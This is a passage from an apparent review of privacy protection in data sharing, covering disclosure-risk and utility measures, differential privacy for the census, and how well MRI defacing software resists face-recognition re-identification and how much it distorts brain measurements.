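The simple classifier gives the worst file a perfect score because it uses only features that the bad simulation copied. Rank swapping, which preserves each variable's distribution exactly but weakens the correlation, scores best on the cumulative gap. Woo and colleagues argue that averaging plus noise is the best method here, since averaging keeps the shape of the data and the noise restores the lost variance. Only the richer classifier clearly ranks that method first.

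They also tested pMSE on 51,016 heads of household from the Current Population Survey. They applied masking steps one after another, so they knew in advance which files were more damaged. pMSE ranked the files correctly, but one version of a rival measure based on clustering gave a file a better score after further masking.

However, the increases in pMSE are hard to reconcile with what an analyst would lose. Swapping race for 10% of households raised pMSE (multiplied by 102,032) by 2.4, while adding weak noise to property taxes raised it by 159. The swap would make the income gap between two racial groups look about 10% too small. The noise had only 1% of the variance of the positive tax bills and would hardly change their average. pMSE measures how easily a classifier detects a change, which can differ a lot from how much the change matters.

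The absolute score is also hard to interpret. The most heavily masked file scored 525, or 0.005 on a scale that ends at 0.25, which looks close to perfect. Yet most of the masked files scored far outside the range that Woo and colleagues found when they compared the original file with random resamples of itself.

Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2021), in *Assessing, Visualizing and Improving the Utility of Synthetic Data*, showed that the utility measures proposed for synthetic records can all be derived from a propensity-score model. Choosing between a narrow and a broad measure therefore means choosing which data to give the classifier. For redacted images, pMSE would probably be too sensitive. A decent classifier can detect a blurred rectangle, so nearly every blurred picture would score close to ¼, whether the blur covered a cigarette or a face.

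### The objection that the map can't tell an agency what to do

Karr himself later doubted how far this approach could go. *Risk-Utility Paradigms for Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (Cox, Karr and Kinney, 2011) argues that weighing risk against utility is a powerful guide to how agencies should think, but falls short as a basis for action. The paper bases this argument on transparency, tables and survey weights, all areas in which agencies have to act.

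Transparency is how much an agency reveals about its masking. The details, like the strength of added noise, help both analysts and snoopers. Keeping them secret can leave people generally unaware that the data were modified at all. This happened with the 2010 US census, for which the Census Bureau swapped records using a confidential algorithm, according to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023). A map that compares only the files leaves out transparency, so two identical files have the same place on it even if only one comes with an explanation of its errors.

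For tables, the usual measure of risk can be wrong. *Disclosure Risk and Data Quality*, a conference paper by Cox from the same year, examines the common rule that a table is safe if it has no small counts, say between 1 and 4. If 90 people in a group of 100 fall in one category and the other categories have no small counts, the table passes, although anyone who knows that a person belongs to the group can guess the category with 90% confidence. If all 100 share the category, the guess is certain and the table still passes. A table with only 2 of the 100 in a category fails, although someone who knew only that a person was in the group would have a 2% chance of being right in guessing that category.

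The rule dates from when this work was done with paper and pencil, and the more likely threat was someone browsing for any small count to exploit. Checks on usefulness were not much better. Cox describes staff comparing a few key estimates and adjusting the data by hand until they felt comfortable, which nobody else could reproduce.

Survey weights complicate both usefulness and disclosure risk. A survey rarely samples everyone at the same rate, so each respondent gets a weight, roughly the number of people he or she stands for. Kim and Karr (2013), in *The Effect of Statistical Disclosure Limitation on Parameter Estimation*, used a census file of 76,450 people in North Carolina. The average income from interest, dividends and rent in that file was $1,605 without weights and $1,304 with them. Most earlier studies of masking had ignored weights, so they may have measured utility against the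 wrong average. Publishing the weights can reveal details of the sample design that the agency meant to withhold, but without them an analyst can't properly estimate a total such as the state's income.

Kim and Karr accept the objection but still use the framework, which needs a risk measure, a utility measure and a *value function* that states how much extra risk a gain in utility would justify. Agencies often can't specify the value function, and predicting what a snooper knows and will try remains very hard. But in Kim and Karr's illustration, the frontier cuts 18 candidate releases to 3 without a value function. The map is therefore defensible as a filter, provided that its axes measure the right things. If Cox's small-count rule is the risk measure, the filter could keep a dangerous table and discard a safe one.

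### Formal privacy and the choices it leaves

Jarmin and colleagues, most of them at the Census Bureau, propose a different measure of risk. They favour *differential privacy*, which compares what a snooper could learn from a publication with what the same snooper could have learned had the target's record been missing or blank. Let $M$ be the program that turns confidential data into a publication, with some randomness in it. In the standard definition, $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of possible publications,

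$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller privacy-loss budget, $\varepsilon$, means stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including a person's true record makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

The guarantee holds whatever the snooper knows, so an agency no longer has to guess, as Duncan and colleagues did, whether the snooper can find the target's record or knows only that the target is rich. The privacy losses from successive publications also add up predictably. Budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 total at most 0.3, whereas two tables that each pass a linkage test can still reveal a secret when combined.

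The comparison also separates a leak from general knowledge. In 2010, 89% of Montana's population was white, so anyone who guessed that a Montanan was white would be right 89% of the time, whether or not the Montanan had answered the census. Jarmin and colleagues say that a measure of *absolute risk*, the snooper's overall chance of being right, would count this as a threat and force the agency to suppress the statistic. Differential privacy counts only what the person's own record adds to that chance.

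Census Bureau researchers compare the approaches on 13 requirements. Differential privacy has working demonstrations for nine of them, comparing a snooper's beliefs before and after publication has them for eight, and absolute risk has them for three. The count for absolute risk drops to one if the snooper must also link a record to the target, as in the tests by Karr and colleagues. The bureau had already used differential privacy for the 2020 census, so its researchers are not neutral judges, but their objection to linkage tests is sound. If ten people match a target's description and all have the same illness, the snooper learns the diagnosis without linking a record to the target.

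A relative guarantee has its own weakness, since it doesn't give anyone's actual chance of exposure. *A Roadmap for Greater Public Use of Privacy-Sensitive Government Data* (2022), a workshop report, warns that such guarantees can't be compared directly with an individual's disclosure risk or with feasible re-identifications. Jarmin and colleagues concede part of this, noting that a tenfold rise in a snooper's confidence may be acceptable if that confidence starts at 0.0001, but less so if it starts higher.

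Agencies must still decide how much risk to accept. *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (2023) urges them to adopt formal methods and expects "legitimate debate" over the acceptable level. In *Towards a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance*, Hawes, Brassell and colleagues (2025) ask at what point an inference becomes a disclosure. If an inference made with 99.99999% certainty is a disclosure, they see no objective way to decide whether one made with 95% or 50% certainty is too.

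The problem of choosing a utility measure also remains. A publication that accurately supported every possible analysis would amount to the confidential data, so an agency has to decide whose analyses to protect. For the 2020 census, the Bureau consulted local officials, tribal leaders, civil rights groups and others, drew up a long list of accuracy measures, and released eight sets of trial data for comment. One narrow target, proposed for voting-rights cases, required the largest demographic group's share of a small place's population to be within 5% of the counted value at least 95% of the time. The Bureau dealt with the dilemma that Karr and colleagues described by using many such narrow measures and asking the data's users which ones mattered.

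Hawes and colleagues doubt that any single number could replace such a list. Suppression can leave every published figure accurate but withhold so many others that no valid analysis is possible. Noise with an average error of zero can still produce a few extreme values that make the data unusable for a particular purpose. Hawes and colleagues also want a system to be able to concentrate protection on the people most at risk, because uniform protection strong enough for unusual people damages everyone else's data for no benefit.

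Differential privacy has no direct counterpart in image redaction, because a generated cigarette isn't the record of a person who could have stayed out of the data. But the advice from Hawes and colleagues on fair comparison still applies. They point out that it would be unfair to compare a system that suppresses every count under 10,000 with one that rounds to the nearest 10, since most of the difference comes from the settings. They recommend using comparable settings or a whole range of them. Karr and colleagues tried each of their eight methods at a single strength, so their results rank eight particular settings, and a weaker rank swap or stronger noise might have changed the order. A study that compares one strength of blur with one strength of image editing has the same limitation.

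## Matching brain scans to photographs: the risk that remains after redaction

Hospitals and universities that share brain scans usually start as statistical agencies do, by deleting names, dates and identity numbers. But a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head records the face as well as the brain. Someone who identifies the person in a scan may also learn the diagnosis, genetic data and cognitive test scores that a study released with it. *Defacing* software removes or replaces the facial features and is meant to leave the brain unchanged. This is localized redaction to protect privacy, and researchers have tested it against photographs of the people scanned.

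### Rebuilding a face from a scan

An MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of brightness values, one for each small block of space, or voxel. Air is dark and tissue is brighter, so a program can choose a cutoff between them and fit a surface around everything brighter, including the person's forehead, nose and chin. The program then renders that surface from several angles and in different lighting. The renders have no hair or skin colour, and the face may be slightly distorted because the person was lying down with padding against the ears. But *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues, 2019) reports that recognition software relies on the shapes and relative sizes of features, which mostly survive.

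The first test used human viewers. Prior, Brunsden and colleagues (2009), in *Facial recognition from volume-rendered magnetic resonance imaging data*, took MRI scans from research archives and asked people to pair faces rebuilt from them with 40 photographs. The researchers counted a viewer as successful if they matched at least four of the 40 correctly, and 40% of viewers did. Someone guessing at random would get one right on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. Clunie, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, mistakenly cite this as a 40% match rate. The 40% is the share of viewers who met the threshold, which they could do with as many as 36 wrong answers.

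Ten years later, Schwarz and colleagues replaced the viewers with software. They recruited 84 volunteers aged 34 to 89 who had recently had a 3D FLAIR scan, a type of MRI that suppresses the signal from fluid and produces very recognizable faces. They photographed each volunteer from five slightly different angles. They then gave Microsoft's Azure face-recognition service the 84 scan-derived faces as the gallery, the set of candidates to search, and submitted the photographs one at a time as queries. For each photograph, the service returned a ranked list of scans with confidence scores, and the researchers summed each scan's scores across a person's five photographs. The correct scan came first for 70 of the 84 people, or 83%, and was in the top five for 80 of them.

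*Changing the face of neuroimaging research* (Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with the same 84 people and 73 new ones, using the same type of scan and a newer version of the Azure model. The model ranked the correct scan first for 153 of 157 people, or 97%. There were nearly twice as many scans to choose from, which should have made the task harder, so the improvement presumably came from the software.

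Microsoft has since restricted access to the service. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) tested free, open-source alternatives on 3D FLAIR scans and photographs of 182 people. The best of them matched 58–59% of participants. The restriction helps, but an attacker using only free software would still identify more than half the participants in a study of that size.

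Match rates also vary with the type of scan. Clunie and colleagues report rates of 78% for CT, 32–41% for PET, and 8% or less for echo-planar imaging, a fast kind of MRI.

### How often defaced scans still match

In 2021, Schwarz and colleagues also ran four defacing programs on the 157 scans and repeated the match. Three of them (mri_deface, pydeface and fsl_deface) line up a ready-made mask with the head and blank the voxels inside the mask. The fourth, the team's own mri_reface, replaces the face with an average face made from 177 other people's scans.

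| Program | What it does | Matched by a less skilled attacker | Matched by a highly skilled attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the face intact | 97% | not needed |
| mri_deface | Blanks the face, often leaving the eyes | 10% | 33% |
| pydeface | Blanks the face, often leaving the eyes | 10% | 38% |
| fsl_deface | Blanks the face and ears | 3% | 28% |
| mri_reface | Replaces the face and ears | 30% | not needed |

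The less skilled attacker submits the defaced scan as it is. Usually the software detects no face in it, so it can't compare the scan with the photographs. But it matched 16 of the 18 scans in which mri_deface left a detectable face. The highly skilled attacker first fills in the removed area with an average face. This adds no information about the person, but it lets the software detect a face and use whatever real features are left.

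The less skilled attacker's low rates are therefore mostly due to failed detection. Testing only that attacker would have made fsl_deface look ten times safer than mri_reface. The skilled attacker's success rates were nearly the same for both tools, at 28% for fsl_deface and 30% for mri_reface, compared with 0.6% for guessing.

Different programs also left different people exposed. The software matched only eight of the 157 people under all four programs. Across the tests, it identified men more often than women, and people with larger heads more often than people with smaller ones. A single match rate per program doesn't show these differences, which participants at higher risk might reasonably want to know about.

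Newer de-facing software does better. In *Comparing de-facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface according to privacy protection*, Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues (2025) tested 207 people and matched 98.1% of them using unmodified scans. The rate fell to 8.2% after a newer version of mri_reface and to 11.6% after MiDeFace, a more recent program. The researchers interpreted this as stronger protection from mri_reface, but the difference is seven people, and their team develops mri_reface. Both rates are much lower than 30% but still well above guessing.

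Checking defaced scans by eye ranks the programs differently from the photograph test. In *DefaceQA* (Khodaei Dolouei, Sadeghi and Kirsten, 2026), raters inspected 200 scans after each of four programs had defaced them. Under a strict criterion that required every facial feature to be gone, mri_deface succeeded on about 5% of scans and pydeface had the highest success rate. Yet in the photograph test, pydeface had the highest match rate when the attacker was skilled. The two studies used different scans, so the comparison is rough. Still, a redaction can look thorough and leave the features that matter to recognition software. Clunie and colleagues note that the eyebrow ridge matters most to modern software, and it lies within a few millimetres of the brain's frontal lobe, so a wider mask there risks disturbing the measurements the scan was made for.

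### Rebuilding removed faces with generative models

An older program, mask_face, blurs the outer contour of the face. A blurred voxel still depends on the original values, so a model trained on enough pairs of blurred and sharp faces can learn to reverse the process. *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection* describes a 2019 experiment in which Abramian and Eklund did this with a generative network, using scans of 581 people. After that finding, comparative tests mostly dropped mask_face. Schwarz and colleagues left it out in 2021 because it gave inadequate protection, and so did Rubbert, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of defacing on automated brain atrophy estimation*.

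Blanked voxels retain none of the original data, so a model can only infer the missing face from what surrounds it, such as the skull and any soft tissue the mask missed. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI*, found that diffusion models can reconstruct faces from defaced head scans. The added privacy risk depends on whether the reconstructed face resembles the person scanned, because a model trained on many heads can produce a convincing but wrong face for almost any skull. Measuring that risk requires trying to match the reconstructed faces to photographs and comparing the results with those for the defaced scans.

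Redacted pictures from an image generator differ here, and the difference makes restoration more of a problem. Someone who wants the forbidden content has no need of the original pixels. If a restoration model draws a plausible cigarette where the blur was, the old man on the bench is smoking again, and it hardly matters whether it is the same cigarette. (That person could also have drawn the whole scene with an unrestricted model, so the redactor's developer isn't responsible for all of that harm.)

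### Known people and unknown people

In the photograph tests, the attacker starts with a named person and looks for that person's scan in a small study. Clunie and colleagues call this a population-to-sample attack. In a sample-to-population attack, the attacker starts with an anonymous scan and searches the whole population for its owner. The second attack is much harder, because each additional candidate is another chance for a stranger's face to score higher than the owner's. The attacker also needs photographs of everyone in the population instead of one person.

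The easier attack requires the attacker to know or suspect that the target took part. Every photographed person in these tests had a scan in the gallery. If the target had not taken part, the attacker could still get a ranked list, with somebody else's scan at the top.

No dataset of paired scans and photographs is large enough to test the harder attack, so Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, simulated it. They represented each person $j$ by a list $x_j$ of 1,000 random numbers, in place of facial measurements. The attacker sees a noisy copy of one person's list, $y = x_i + \text{noise}$, and picks the person whose list is nearest:

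$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\min_j \lVert y - x_j \rVert$$

The guess is right if the true list is nearer to $y$ than anyone else's. Jwa and colleagues set the noise so that accuracy among 157 simulated people was about 10% in one run and 38% in another, the two rates Schwarz and colleagues had found for pydeface. They then kept the noise fixed and enlarged the pool. To get realistic pool sizes, they imagined a study of adults aged 20 to 49 in the Pittsburgh area and took the population figures from the census.

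| Who could be the match | Pool | Less skilled attacker | Highly skilled attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original test group | 157 | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| Black women aged 25–29 | 6,500 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| Women aged 25–29 | 70,000 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Women aged 20–49 | 423,000 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| Adults aged 20–49 | 865,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

When the pool is ten times as large, the skilled attacker's accuracy falls on average to about a third of what it was, and the other attacker's to just over a fifth. Knowing the target's sex, age band and race undoes much of this protection, which is a reason to be careful about the demographic columns that accompany the scans.

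Jwa and colleagues conclude that the headline match rates greatly overstate the practical risk. They add that nobody has reported a re-identification of neuroimaging data outside academic demonstrations, and that an attacker could often learn the same things more easily elsewhere, such as on social media. In their analysis, defaced scans still meet US rules, which depend on whether a person's identity is "readily ascertainable" or whether the risk of identification is very small. The EU standard is stricter, and they expect defaced scans to count as personal data under it whatever the match rate. They recommend defacing as best practice for open sharing and oppose a general move to restricted access.

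The best reply, from their discussion, is that an attacker who already suspects that a particular person is in a dataset needs to search only that dataset. The widely used Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative dataset has about 5,000 participants at roughly 50 centres. An attacker who knows where the target lives can narrow the search to about 100 candidates, fewer than in the original test. The relevant rates are then close to 10% and 38% again, at least for the 2021 software. Duncan and colleagues found the same difference between snoopers who could pinpoint the target's record and those who couldn't.

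The simulation's accuracy also depends on how well its random numbers represent real faces, which resemble one another within families and age groups. It isn't obvious how that resemblance would change the curve. A scan can still help identify someone when the rate of first-place matches is low. Among 865,000 people, a success rate of 0.6% is about 5,000 times the rate for guessing, so a patient attacker could use the ranking as a shortlist and check it against other information.

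Jwa and colleagues are probably right about strangers who search public photographs. Their argument is much less reassuring for a participant whose employer or former spouse knows about the study, since people like these may have the strongest motive to look for a match. A re-identification rate averaged across both situations would not describe either one accurately.

### Attackers who hold another scan

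Defacing deliberately leaves the brain intact, and brains are distinctive. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which the attacker compared brain features instead of faces and still identified 66–73% of people after each of four defacing methods. In their own tests, they replaced each scan with its embedding from a neural network. For the most revealing network, the nearest other embedding belonged to the same person up to 99% of the time in a dataset of 69 people, and over 90% of the time in a dataset of 150.

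A large gallery protects less against this kind of attack. *Automatic Personal Identification Using a Single MRI Slice* reports over 96% correct first choices among 5,770 people, from one slice of an MRI scan compared with earlier images. The simulated face-matcher had managed 8.6% at best in a pool of similar size. (These were routine clinical images, and the most distinctive regions, the nasal septum and the maxillary sinus, are close enough to the face that defacing might damage them.)

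For now, the main obstacle to this attack is a shortage of reference scans. Almost everyone's face is online, while scans with names attached stay in hospital systems. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) reports the ratings of 26 specialists, including both Jwa and Eklund, who gave this shortage heavy weight. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the likelihood of re-identification at 4 for intact head scans and 2 for defaced ones. They rated the likelihood of singling a person out at 4 even after defacing. Singling out means recognizing that two scans come from the same person without knowing who it is. The ratings assume that the software removed the face instead of blurring it, and that the person has no visible abnormality of the skull or brain.

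### Risk depends on the attacker and the date

Gomatam and colleagues wrote disclosure risk as $R(d)$, a property of the release $d$. For head scans it has to be something like $R(d, a, t)$, where $t$ is the date of the test and $a$ is the attacker, including their software, skill, gallery and prior knowledge.

Published match rates for mri_reface fell from 30% in 2021 to 8.2% in 2025, and improvements to the program probably explain much of the fall. At the workshop that Clunie and colleagues summarize, another team reported a rate of zero for it and three other programs, but that team used an open-source face-recognition package because access to Azure was too restricted. The best free packages that Prakaashana and colleagues tried missed about 40% of people even with their faces intact, so a zero from such software may be due more to a weak attack than to the redaction. Testing redaction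 therefore requires running the same attack on the unredacted originals as a control. A drop from 98% to 8% shows how much the redaction reduced matching, but a rate of zero means little if the attack would have failed anyway.

The date matters because attackers get better at identifying people from files that have already been released. Between 2019 and 2021, the match rate on intact scans rose from 83% to 97% with no change to the scans. A single paper discredited blurring, which had been a standard precaution. Pernet and colleagues therefore present their ratings as evidence for particular decisions, which may need periodic revision as identification methods and reference databases develop, rather than as fixed properties of the data.

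Anyone reporting residual risk should therefore name the version of the redaction program, the software used in the attack, the size of the gallery, what the attacker knew and the date of the test. Retesting is easy once a team has the photographs and consent. Acting on a bad result is harder, because the archive can deface its own copies again but can't recall the ones people have already downloaded.

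## Removing faces from brain scans: the effect on medical measurements

Most people who download a shared brain scan want to measure something in it, such as the volume of the brain or the thickness of its outer layer, the cortex. They usually use a program that finds the brain in the scan, divides it into regions and measures each one. Defacing should not change these measurements, because the area it removes does not include the brain. In several studies the measurements changed anyway, and sometimes the program stopped working.

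### How a change to the face affects a measurement of the brain

The simplest cause is a mask that takes some of the brain along with the face. Buimer, Schnack and colleagues (2021), in *De-identification procedures for magnetic resonance images*, looked for this in scans of 25 children aged 8 to 11, 16 young adults and 43 older adults. Three raters checked the slices of every scan. The table gives the share of people for whom defacing had removed or blurred more than a few brain voxels near the face:

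| Program | Children | Young adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| fsl_deface | 85% | 34% | 0% |
| mask_face | 100% | 10% | 6% |
| mri_deface | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Developers usually tune face-removal programs on scans of healthy adults. The gap between brain and skull widens with age as the brain shrinks, which probably explains why a mask that spares a 70-year-old's brain cuts into a nine-year-old's. A finer setting of mask_face spared the brain in every child and young adult tested, but it may cover less of the face.

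Removing the face can change measurements even when the brain is left intact. Measuring software usually begins by aligning the head with a standard template, a step called registration, and it may use the skull and face for this. *Facing privacy in neuroimaging* (de Sitter, Visser and colleagues, 2019) reports signs of this problem in a program called SIENAX, which measures the brain's volume and then multiplies it by a scaling factor to correct for head size. SIENAX gets this factor by registering the brain and skull to a template. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the original scans, the uncorrected volumes scored between 0.93 and 0.98 after defacing, and the corrected volumes between 0.72 and 0.90, so much of the damage seems to arise in the scaling step.

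Defacing may also affect measurements through brightness. Programs sort voxels into grey matter, white matter and fluid partly by how bright they are, and some may use the background of the scan to calibrate this. Rubbert and colleagues suggest that blanking the face disturbs the calibration, because they found large errors in scans whose brains looked untouched. Khodaei Dolouei and colleagues found that all four defacing programs they ran occasionally made slight changes to the brightness of nearly the whole scan, including areas outside the programs' own masks, mri_deface most of all.

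Image researchers compute a score called background fidelity, which measures how similar two images are outside the edited region. It would detect stray brightness changes but not a registration error, because the brain's voxels can be identical in both versions of a scan even when the software calculates different brain volumes.

mri_reface replaces the face instead of deleting it for this reason. Software built for whole heads then receives something close to a whole head. The program also leaves every voxel inside its estimate of the skull's interior unchanged. In their 2021 comparison, Schwarz and colleagues found that it had the smallest effect on measurements in more analysis programs than any of its three rivals, although the differences were modest.

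### Failure, noise and bias

Let $a_i$ be a measurement from person $i$'s intact scan and $b_i$ the same measurement after defacing. *Failure* means that the software returns no $b_i$ at all. For the scans that do go through, let $d_i = b_i - a_i$. The average difference, $\bar d$, is the *bias*, and the spread of the differences around that average, $s_d$, is the *noise*. The mean squared difference is the sum of the two squares:

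$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2 = \bar d^{\,2} + s_d^2$$

De Sitter and colleagues measured all three. Besides the 110 people whose brain volumes they measured with SIENAX, they studied 70 patients with multiple sclerosis, which leaves small lesions in the brain, and 84 with glioblastoma, a brain tumour. They defaced every scan with mri_deface, mask_face and QuickShear, which cuts the head along a flat plane and blanks the face side. The median volume on intact scans was 2.7 mL for lesions and 34.8 mL for tumours.

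| Measurement | Program | Analysis failed | Agreement (ICC) | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion volume | QuickShear | 4% | 0.992 | 0.00 mL |
| Lesion volume | mask_face | 0% | 0.988 | +0.23 mL |
| Lesion volume | mri_deface | 19% | 0.998 | 0.00 mL |
| Tumour volume | QuickShear | 17% | 0.843 | −2.46 mL |
| Tumour volume | mask_face | 2% | 0.312 | −1.31 mL |
| Tumour volume | mri_deface | 1% | 0.810 | −3.28 mL |

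The analyses failed on at most 2% of intact scans. For lesions, mri_deface mainly caused analyses to fail, while mask_face mainly introduced bias, making lesions look larger by a statistically significant amount. For tumours, mask_face mostly added noise. The average volume didn't change significantly, but individual volumes agreed poorly with the originals. Random variation in the software can't explain these results, because analysing the same intact scan twice gave nearly identical volumes.

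Noise, failed scans and bias have different consequences for a researcher who has only the defaced scans and averages a measurement over many patients. Noise largely cancels out, and the researcher can see what remains as a wider confidence interval. Failed scans drop out of the average, so if the software fails more often on badly affected patients, the average describes a healthier group than the study recruited. Bias shifts the average by its full amount without widening the confidence interval, so the researcher can't see it there.

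Averages in evaluations can hide the same two losses. To compare the programs on the same patients, de Sitter and colleagues excluded anyone for whom any step had failed, which left 55 of the 70 patients with multiple sclerosis and 66 of the 84 with tumours. As a result, mri_deface has both the best agreement in the table (0.998) and the highest failure rate (19%).

The agreement score also says little about bias. It is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

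$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{bias}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{people}}$ is the variance between people, $\sigma^2_{\text{bias}}$ the variance due to the consistent gap between intact and defaced scans, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ the rest. Suppose defacing adds the same amount to everybody's measurement, equal to a fifth of the standard deviation between people, and no noise. The bias term is then half the square of 0.2, or 0.02, and the ICC is 1/1.02, or 0.98. That looks excellent, yet many brain-imaging studies are looking for differences no larger than this.

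If defacing shifts the measurements from every scan by the same amount, the difference between patients and healthy volunteers stays correct. Buimer and colleagues expect most studies to be safe for this reason. The difference can be wrong if the shift varies with age or diagnosis, or if only some of the scans are defaced.

Defacing can also change where software marks lesions while barely changing their total volume, which is a serious loss for a doctor who needs to know where the lesions are. De Sitter and colleagues compared the lesions marked on the intact and defaced scans using the Dice score, which is twice the volume marked on both scans divided by the sum of the two marked volumes. After mri_deface, total lesion volume had hardly changed, but a quarter of the patients had a Dice score of 0.39 or less. The lesion-marking software had missed some lesions and marked healthy tissue elsewhere,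 and the two errors nearly cancelled in the total.

### How ADNI-4 chose a program

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) has scanned volunteers repeatedly since the early 2000s to track the progress of the disease. Its leaders originally decided against removing faces from the scans (defacing) because they feared it would harm the measurements and considered the privacy risk theoretical. They reconsidered in late 2018, after seeing how well face-recognition software could match scans to photographs. *Implementation and validation of face de-identification (de-facing) in ADNI4* (Schwarz, Choe and colleagues, 2024) describes how the study chose defacing software for its fourth phase, ADNI4.

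An expert committee reviewed 11 published face-removal programs and chose four. It favoured programs that large studies already used, that replaced the face as well as removing it, and that ADNI could realistically install with the developer's help, though it made exceptions. The four were mri_reface, fsl_deface, BIC, and the HCP/XNAT pipeline, which uses the same masking method as mask_face.

The test set had 183 scans, three from each of 61 participants, taken at different times. The participants ranged from cognitively healthy to demented, and the committee included a high share of Black and Hispanic participants to avoid choosing a program that worked worse for them. Each program had to process all 183 scans with the same settings and no manual corrections, so that failures would stay in the results.

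Three raters compared the rebuilt faces with the originals and scored how recognizable six features were, from the eyebrows to the chin. When fsl_deface worked, its faces were the least recognizable. But it occasionally left much of the face in place, and about 2% of its ratings were in the top two grades for recognizability. BIC and HCP/XNAT didn't remove the ears. The output of mri_reface still looked like a face, and sometimes resembled the participant, because some people look like the average face. But mri_reface never left a whole original face in place.

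The raters also checked whether the programs had preserved the brain. All four mostly had, but fsl_deface removed some voxels from its upper front. Two raters said this happened occasionally, and one said it happened frequently.

Four research groups then ran ADNI's routine analyses on the intact and defaced scans without being told which program had produced which files. They compared the results using the ICC and the average bias. The last column counts how many of the six possible pairs of programs differed significantly in bias:

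| Routine measurement | ICC with intact scans | Pairs with different bias |
|---|---|---|
| Average cortical thickness | 0.97 | 1 of 6 |
| Volume of structures below the cortex | 0.98 | 1 of 6 |
| Volume of the entorhinal cortex | 1.00 | 4 of 6 |
| Yearly shrinkage of the parahippocampal cortex | 0.98–0.99 | 2 of 6 |
| Whole-brain volume | 1.00 | 5 of 6 |

The biases were all small, and the committee judged even the significant differences too slight to matter in practice. The study's measurements therefore showed that defacing was acceptable, but not which tool was best. The committee chose mri_reface mainly for its reliability, since it had the fewest complete failures to remove a face and altered the fewest brains. *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4*, a conference abstract by Schwarz, Tosun and colleagues (2025), reports that mri_reface altered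 no brains. The committee rejected fsl_deface chiefly because it altered the brain more often.

Convenience also favored mri_reface. Schwarz, its developer and the lead author of both papers, already worked closely with ADNI and could adapt the program, and his institution, the Mayo Clinic, was going to do the defacing. The committee kept him and his team out of the design, analysis and decisions in this round, apart from having them run their own program and supply software for rebuilding faces.

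The paper reports other weaknesses. The committee hadn't thought about ears when it chose the four finalists, but ears strongly influenced the ratings. It had no photographs of the participants, so it judged privacy by eye, which can rank programs differently from a face-recognition test. Reviewers wanted more analysis of variability, but the authors declined to add it because the paper was meant to record how the committee made its decision.

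Before adopting mri_reface, ADNI tested a newer version on 100 other participants and added types of scan that the first round had left out. One group compared each scan with its own defaced copy, using software that measures how much a brain has shrunk between two scans. The result should have been zero, and it averaged −0.014%, with a standard deviation of 0.10%. Whole-brain volume differed by an average of −0.041%, with a standard deviation of 0.51%, so a single person's volume could easily be off by half a percent even though the average was almost exact. For measurements from positron emission tomography (PET), the average size of the difference ranged from 0.26% to 2.94%.

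This second test was particularly relevant because ADNI did not deface the scans from its earlier phases. Researchers around the world had already downloaded them, so defacing the originals would have achieved little. Comparisons between ADNI-4 and earlier phases therefore set defaced scans against intact ones, and a constant bias from defacing no longer cancels out. ADNI also releases diffusion and functional MRI without defacing, because earlier research found little risk of identification from them, so those scans lose no utility.

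### Large errors in a few scans

The best program for ADNI's routine analyses may not be the best for other analyses. In a later test on 300 participants, Schwarz and colleagues found that MiDeFace had slightly smaller effects than mri_reface on two analysis packages, while mri_reface did better on a third.

Rubbert and colleagues reached yet another ranking when they studied brain atrophy, the loss of tissue. They analysed scans of 268 ADNI participants with Alzheimer's disease, using software that compares each point of the grey matter with that of healthy people of the same age and sex. The software gives each point a z-score, the number of standard deviations from normal, and treats scores between −2.5 and 2.5 as within expected limits. For each scan, they computed the root-mean-square difference between the z-scores before and after defacing.

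They also needed to know how large a difference is normal. For 67 patients, ADNI had taken two intact scans in one session, and the differences between those two averaged 0.28. Rubbert and colleagues set their limit at 0.33, the 75th percentile. The table shows the results for accelerated scans, which take less time but are usually noisier:

| Program | Failed | Average difference | Largest difference | Above 0.33 |
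|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two intact scans (not accelerated)* | *0 of 67* | *0.28* | *0.58* | *a quarter, by definition* |
| PyDeface | 0 of 114 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0 |
| mri_reface | 0 of 114 | 0.10 | 2.23 | 2 |
| spm_deface | 2 of 114 | 0.18 | 2.89 | 7 |
| fsl_deface | 0 of 114 | 0.23 | 2.49 | 18 |
| afni_refacer | 0 of 114 | 0.28 | 2.07 | 16 |
| mri_deface | 30 of 114 | 0.30 | 2.44 | 15 |

Across both types of scan, the share above the limit ranged from 0 to 17.9%, with mri_deface the highest. The size of the errors is more worrying than that percentage, because 25% of repeated intact scans exceed the same limit. No pair of intact scans differed by more than 0.58, but five of the six programs produced at least one difference above 2, nearly enough to move a typical point from average to abnormal. The averages don't show this, since fsl_deface had a lower average than repeat scanning but still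 pushed 18 scans over the limit.

The 17.9% also excludes the 30 scans that failed, since it is 15 of the 84 that went through. Counting those failures, mri_deface left 45 of 114 scans, or nearly 40%, either unusable or over the limit.

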